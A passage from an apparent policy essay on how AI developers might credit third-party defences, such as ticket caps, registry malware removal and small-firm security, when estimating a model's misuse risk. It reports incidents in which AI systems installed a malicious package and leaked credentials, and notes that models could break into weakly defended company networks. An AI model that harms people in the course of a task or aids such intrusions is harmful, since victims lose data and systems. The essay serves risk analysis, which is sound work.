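| Unquantified margin | As above, but it may mention sellers' caps | As above, but it may mention the registry's scanner | As above, with little to mention |
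| Tested agreements | Credit at the sellers that agree | Credit for harm prevented after removal | Usually no credit |
| Count fully | Credit for the caps sellers already have | Credit for the registry's usual speed | Little credit if the estimate is honest |

Ticket buying is the easiest case for counting third-party defences. If a seller allows four tickets per payment card, a reseller who wants 200 needs 50 cards. The developer of a hosted agent can count what each user buys through that agent, but it cannot see what the same person buys through others. The seller can see all the purchases on a card, whichever agent makes them, but it has mixed interests because it earns as much from a reseller's order as from a fan's. An agreement could commit the seller to enforcing the cap, and the developer could have its new agent try to exceed it in a test sale. The harm is also limited, and the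 seller can cancel tickets before the concert. Even if some sellers enforced the caps badly, counting them fully would therefore be a tolerable mistake.

Speed matters more when malware is in a package registry. Suppose 15 new systems would install a malicious package each hour for a day. If the registry removed the package after one hour, it would prevent 345 of the 360 installations, or about 96%. The developer and the registry could measure the removal time using harmless test packages written by the new model, and the developer could then deduct the 345 prevented installations from the total.

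It could not deduct the first 15. In the Claude Mythos 5 incident, one system installed the package before PyPI removed it, and leaked credentials. A targeted attack may need only one installation. The developer would still have to rely on its own safeguards to prevent that harm, and if a rule counted the registry fully, the 96% could easily obscure that harm. A non-profit foundation runs PyPI, so who pays for extra scanning is also a more pressing question than it would be at a large shop.

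Small firms have almost no defences that a safety case could count. In April, AISI concluded that Claude Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. More capable models have since appeared, and the typical small firm has no security team to negotiate an agreement or respond to a warning. A developer that assumed average defences would understate the risk, because attackers can look for firms with weaker ones.

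A developer might get some credit by working with a supplier that many small firms share. A hosting company that automatically installs patches for 100,000 customers could agree to tests and report changes, which no single customer could do. The credit would cover only flaws that the patches repair, and patches don't stop a model from using a leaked password. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in most of the summer's incidents, the models got in by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

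Tested agreements are therefore the best basis for reducing a developer's risk estimate, but for now they would cover few harms. Developers could still treat other defences as an extra safety margin without putting a number on it. Counting the whole setting, including the weakness of small firms, is more useful to a government deciding which defences to pay for, because it needs the most realistic forecast it can get and is not asking anyone to accept the risk of a release.
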